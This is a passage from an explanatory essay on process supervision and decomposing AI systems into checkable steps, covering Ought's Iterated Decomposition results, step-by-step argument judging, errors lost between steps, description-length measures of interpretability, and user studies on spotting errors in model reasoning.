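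Ought concedes that training a whole system on its final results will almost always improve its score on any one measure. But it also changes the components, which may stop doing what their names suggest. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has a part that seems to model how the game changes after a move. Training adjusted all the parts together to win games, so that part may not represent the game in a way people can follow. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end have replaced more structured ones. Developers may therefore have to give up some performance to keep a system easy to check.

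In mathematics, supervising steps has improved performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model, a network that scores solutions, was much more reliable when it learned from feedback on individual steps. OpenAI didn't know whether this would hold in other fields, where it is often harder to say whether a step is correct.

### Finding and repairing the faulty component

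*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought used explicit steps to improve Elicit, its research assistant for scientific papers. A developer writes a simple program of model calls, runs it on papers with known answers, and picks out the wrong results. The developer then looks through the calls' inputs and outputs to find the component where each mistake began, changes it, and reruns the program. Ought built a tool, ICE, that displays the calls as a tree and lets the developer compare all the calls to one function.

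The starting program had two components. The first ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and passed the top one to the second, a version of GPT-3, which answered from that paragraph. When asked whether clinical trials had used a placebo, the program got 14 trials wrong. All 14 had used one, and each time the first component had failed to pass on the clearest evidence.

The researchers made two repairs. First, they had the model look for a placebo in each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Second, they had it list the groups of patients in the trial and decide whether any had received a placebo, because the researchers read papers this way themselves. They found from the record of calls that the first repair accounted for nearly all the improvement. The table gives accuracy on each task for the starting program and the best version.

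| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What the placebo was | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments a paper describes | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups of patients took part | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well patients kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

In 80% of its mistakes about how well patients kept to the treatment, the system answered that the paper didn't include this information when it did. In all 51 of these cases, the answering component had never received the information. When the researchers tested that component alone by giving it the right paragraphs, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so even perfect paragraph selection would have left almost a quarter of the answers wrong. A better selection method raised accuracy to 61%, and adding worked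 examples to the answering prompt raised it to 70%. The same two changes produced the improvement on language-processing papers, a subject the researchers hadn't used to develop them.

These cases show that developers can use explicit components to locate a fault and measure the effect of a repair. The gains didn't come just from reading more text, because a single call with the paper in its prompt scored only 69% and 30% on the two placebo tasks. However, the numbers of mistakes the researchers analysed match the error rates on the test sets, so those mistakes may have come from the test sets. If the researchers saw them before choosing the repairs, the final scores are somewhat inflated. They also didn't compare the time spent finding and repairing faults with the time needed to improve a less divided system.

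The method also depends on knowing the right answers, because the developer uses them to find the failures to investigate. Ought's first argument for process supervision was about tasks where nobody has those answers.

### Judging one step without seeing the rest

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that tested whether people could check an argument without knowing the answer or seeing the whole argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by listing subclaims and supporting each with quotes from the review. A second expert chose quotes that counted against each step.

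The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step passed. The table uses the pass marks that let through the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the passing claims true.

| What the judges saw | Passing claims that were true | True claims that passed | Overall accuracy |
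|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and other settings gave accuracies as low as 55%. The experiment covered about 50 arguments, and Ought couldn't tell whether the version with subclaims was better than the one with quotes alone. Some judges of the longer version also saw more text. The results are modest evidence that people can catch some bad arguments this way, but judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

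The rule that every step must pass also becomes stricter as arguments get longer. If judges wrongly reject 10% of sound steps, an argument with four sound steps passes 66% of the time, and one with twenty passes 12%. Using several judges per step helps only with mistakes they don't share, and the same limit applies to MAKER's votes.

### Sound steps that lead to a wrong answer

With a more typical pass mark, nine false claims got through. In eight of them, judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One such claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules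 allowed only quotes, and a quote can't show that evidence is missing.

Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer was calling adults immature. Other passages made their ages clear (one was a college graduate), but these passages were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short rebuttal.

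A word can also change meaning between two steps, making the final answer wrong even though each step is right. Suppose a program uses four calls to work out how old the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* turned in the year it came out.

| Subquestion | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*? | John Boyne |
| In what year was John Boyne born? | 1971 |
| In what year did *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* come out? | 2008 |
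| What is 2008 − 1971? | 37 |

A person checking one line at a time could approve all four, because a film with that title came out in 2008. But the first line is about the novel, which came out in 2006, so the third line doesn't match the first, and the answer should be 35.

In the 51 failures on the clinical trials, a needed fact was never passed to the answering component. Its output correctly stated that the paragraph it was given didn't contain the information, so a person who checked only that call would have found nothing wrong.

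A handoff between steps can lose a warning as well as a fact. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 recalled some baseball statistics and marked them as uncertain. Later steps each agreed with the one before, but they repeated the numbers as established facts without any new evidence.

A wrong step can also be harmless. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to AIME problems played no part in reaching the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. A checker that required every step to be correct would reject many correct solutions of this kind. To determine whether an error matters, a checker has to identify which later steps use it.

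### Checks that cover several steps

One remedy is to require calls to return more information. If the third call had to return "2008, the film", a program or a person could see that it didn't match the author of the novel. An interface could also record where a fact came from and how certain it is. The types in Bottman and Richardson's operads provide a similar check by keeping a date out of a blank meant for a person. They wouldn't separate the novel's date from the film's unless somebody had defined two types of date, so this kind of check only catches confusions that a designer has thought of.

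Another remedy is to let neighbouring steps share some context. Reppert and colleagues tried this by having a model add explanations in square brackets to each paragraph, based on the paragraphs before it. Compared with the same selection method without explanations, which is a fairer baseline than the original program they use, accuracy rose from 55% to 65% for identifying experiments, but fell from 78% to 75% for groups of patients and from 61% to 54% for adherence to treatment. Most paragraphs on adherence already made sense alone, and the explanations introduced confusion. Shared context also gives each checker more to read and can bring back the outside influences that isolation removes.

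The most direct way to catch errors between steps is to test the whole process on questions with known answers. A test on Boyne's age would show that 37 is wrong, and the record of calls would help a developer find out why. When nobody knows the answer, Bottman, Liu and Richardson's comparison of whole and divided questions can still reveal some mistakes.

Ought suggested letting critics write objections in their own words instead of only quoting the review. A critic who had read the whole review could then say that nothing in it showed excitement about the political statement. The judges would still see one step at a time, but they would depend on that critic.

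### When dividing a system makes it simpler

Splitting a process into smaller steps makes each step easier to check but adds connections between steps, which also need checking. A chain of 20 steps has 19 connections if each step uses only the previous result, and 190 if each step uses all the earlier results. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to weigh the simpler steps against the added connections. The paper is about the internal computation of neural networks, but the same method can apply to a program of separate calls.

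They measure complexity by description length, the number of bits it takes to write a description in a chosen code. The total has three terms:

L = L(wiring) + L(parts) + L(interpretation).

How hard a decomposed process is to interpret depends on the length of a diagram showing how the parts connect, the total length of the descriptions of what each part computes, and the effort needed to explain those computations in human terms. Splitting a part in two makes the diagram longer, but it can make the descriptions much shorter.

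Their paper illustrates the idea with a model that classifies animals and their colours. In a version with invented numbers, the model receives one of 16 codes for the animal and one of 16 for the colour. A single lookup table needs a row for each of the 256 combinations, and each row takes 8 bits to name one animal and one colour. With two separate lookup tables, each needs only 16 rows of 4 bits. The table below assumes that connecting the two lookup tables takes 50 bits, and that giving every row its own part would take 10 bits of wiring per row.

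| Division | Parts | Wiring | Total before interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table for every combination | 2,048 bits | 0 | 2,048 bits |
| One table for animals and one for colours | 128 bits | 50 bits | 178 bits |
| A separate part for every row | 128 bits | 320 bits | 448 bits |

The first split helps because animals and colours are independent, so the large table repeats the same information many times. The second split makes every part trivial to understand, but it removes no more repetition, so the extra connections between parts make the description longer.

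The first split saves 1,870 bits, but if it had produced two parts that each stored a mixture of animal and colour information, explaining those mixtures might have taken more than 1,870 extra bits. The split would then have made the system harder to understand overall. Gauderis and colleagues call the general rule a parsimony criterion. A split that leaves the system's behaviour unchanged lowers the total number of bits only when it saves more on parts and wiring than it adds to interpretation.

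Interpretation depends on the reader, and nobody has a standard way to measure it in bits. Gauderis and colleagues prove that a shorter structural description always gives a better explanation if the code assigns shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to interpret. This condition assumes most of what we would like to know. They defend it by conjecturing that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, though they note that their formal results don't depend on the conjecture.

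Requiring an explanation to describe every part accurately gives less protection if the requirement allows small errors. If each of ten parts doubles any error in its input, an error in the first part's output will be 512 times as large after passing through the other nine. Ten descriptions that are each nearly right can therefore give an inaccurate account of the whole process.

### Whether people find more errors

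Some studies with human participants support decomposition. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Xie and colleagues in which people were better at judging whether a model was right if they could ask it subquestions. More recent studies have looked at written reasoning.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and asked 50 people to look for errors. The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then inserted one error into some of the solutions. The table compares an ordinary chain of thought with the two formats that divide the problem most explicitly. Plan-and-solve divides it into a plan and its execution, and least-to-most divides it into a series of subproblems.

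| | Chain of thought | Plan-and-solve | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors that people located | 95.5% | 57.1% | 90.5% |
| Correct solutions in which people saw an error | 7.7% | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| Ease of understanding, out of 5 | 4.12 | 3.62 | 3.28 |
| People who preferred the format overall | 22% | 26% | 22% |

People liked the divided formats at least as much as chain of thought, but didn't check them more accurately. More people said errors were easiest to locate in least-to-most than in any other format. Explicit subproblems also didn't help people agree on which step mattered most, and agreement was lower for least-to-most than for chain of thought.

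The differences between chain of thought and least-to-most are less certain than the percentages suggest. Each person checked one solution in each format, so the location scores work out at 21 of 22 errors for chain of thought and 19 of 21 for least-to-most. Two different answers could have reversed the order. Chance is a less likely explanation for plan-and-solve's lower score. The test also differed slightly between formats, because the researchers inserted errors into factual questions only for least-to-most and one other format.

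The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, so a reader could keep a whole solution in mind and dividing it had little benefit. The main results also measure accuracy, so they don't show whether people find errors faster in divided reasoning. A stronger test would time people looking for errors in solutions with a hundred steps or more.

When Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, people complained that long chains of thought overloaded them and that they couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises. The researchers then built ReasonDiag, which splits a finished chain of thought into sentences and uses a language model to identify which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web search results. To check the logic, it translates each step into formal statements and uses a solver to test whether the conclusion follows from its premises.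 The display marks suspect steps in red and draws lines to the later steps that rely on them.

On 13 chains of thought with about 2,000 sentences in total, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, compared with 66% for GPT-5 with a standard prompt. But only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong, compared with 43% for GPT-5. The researchers accepted more false alarms because a person can check a short list of flagged steps faster than the whole text.

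Sixteen people tried the system on two problems and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for helping them locate errors. In one case, a mathematics student followed the red lines back through 97 steps to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing that digit. These are the users' own ratings, and the study had no comparison group reading plain text, so it is weak evidence that the display made them faster or more accurate. Some users also had trouble following the lines, which piled up when one step affected many others. One participant said it became impossible to tell which steps they joined.
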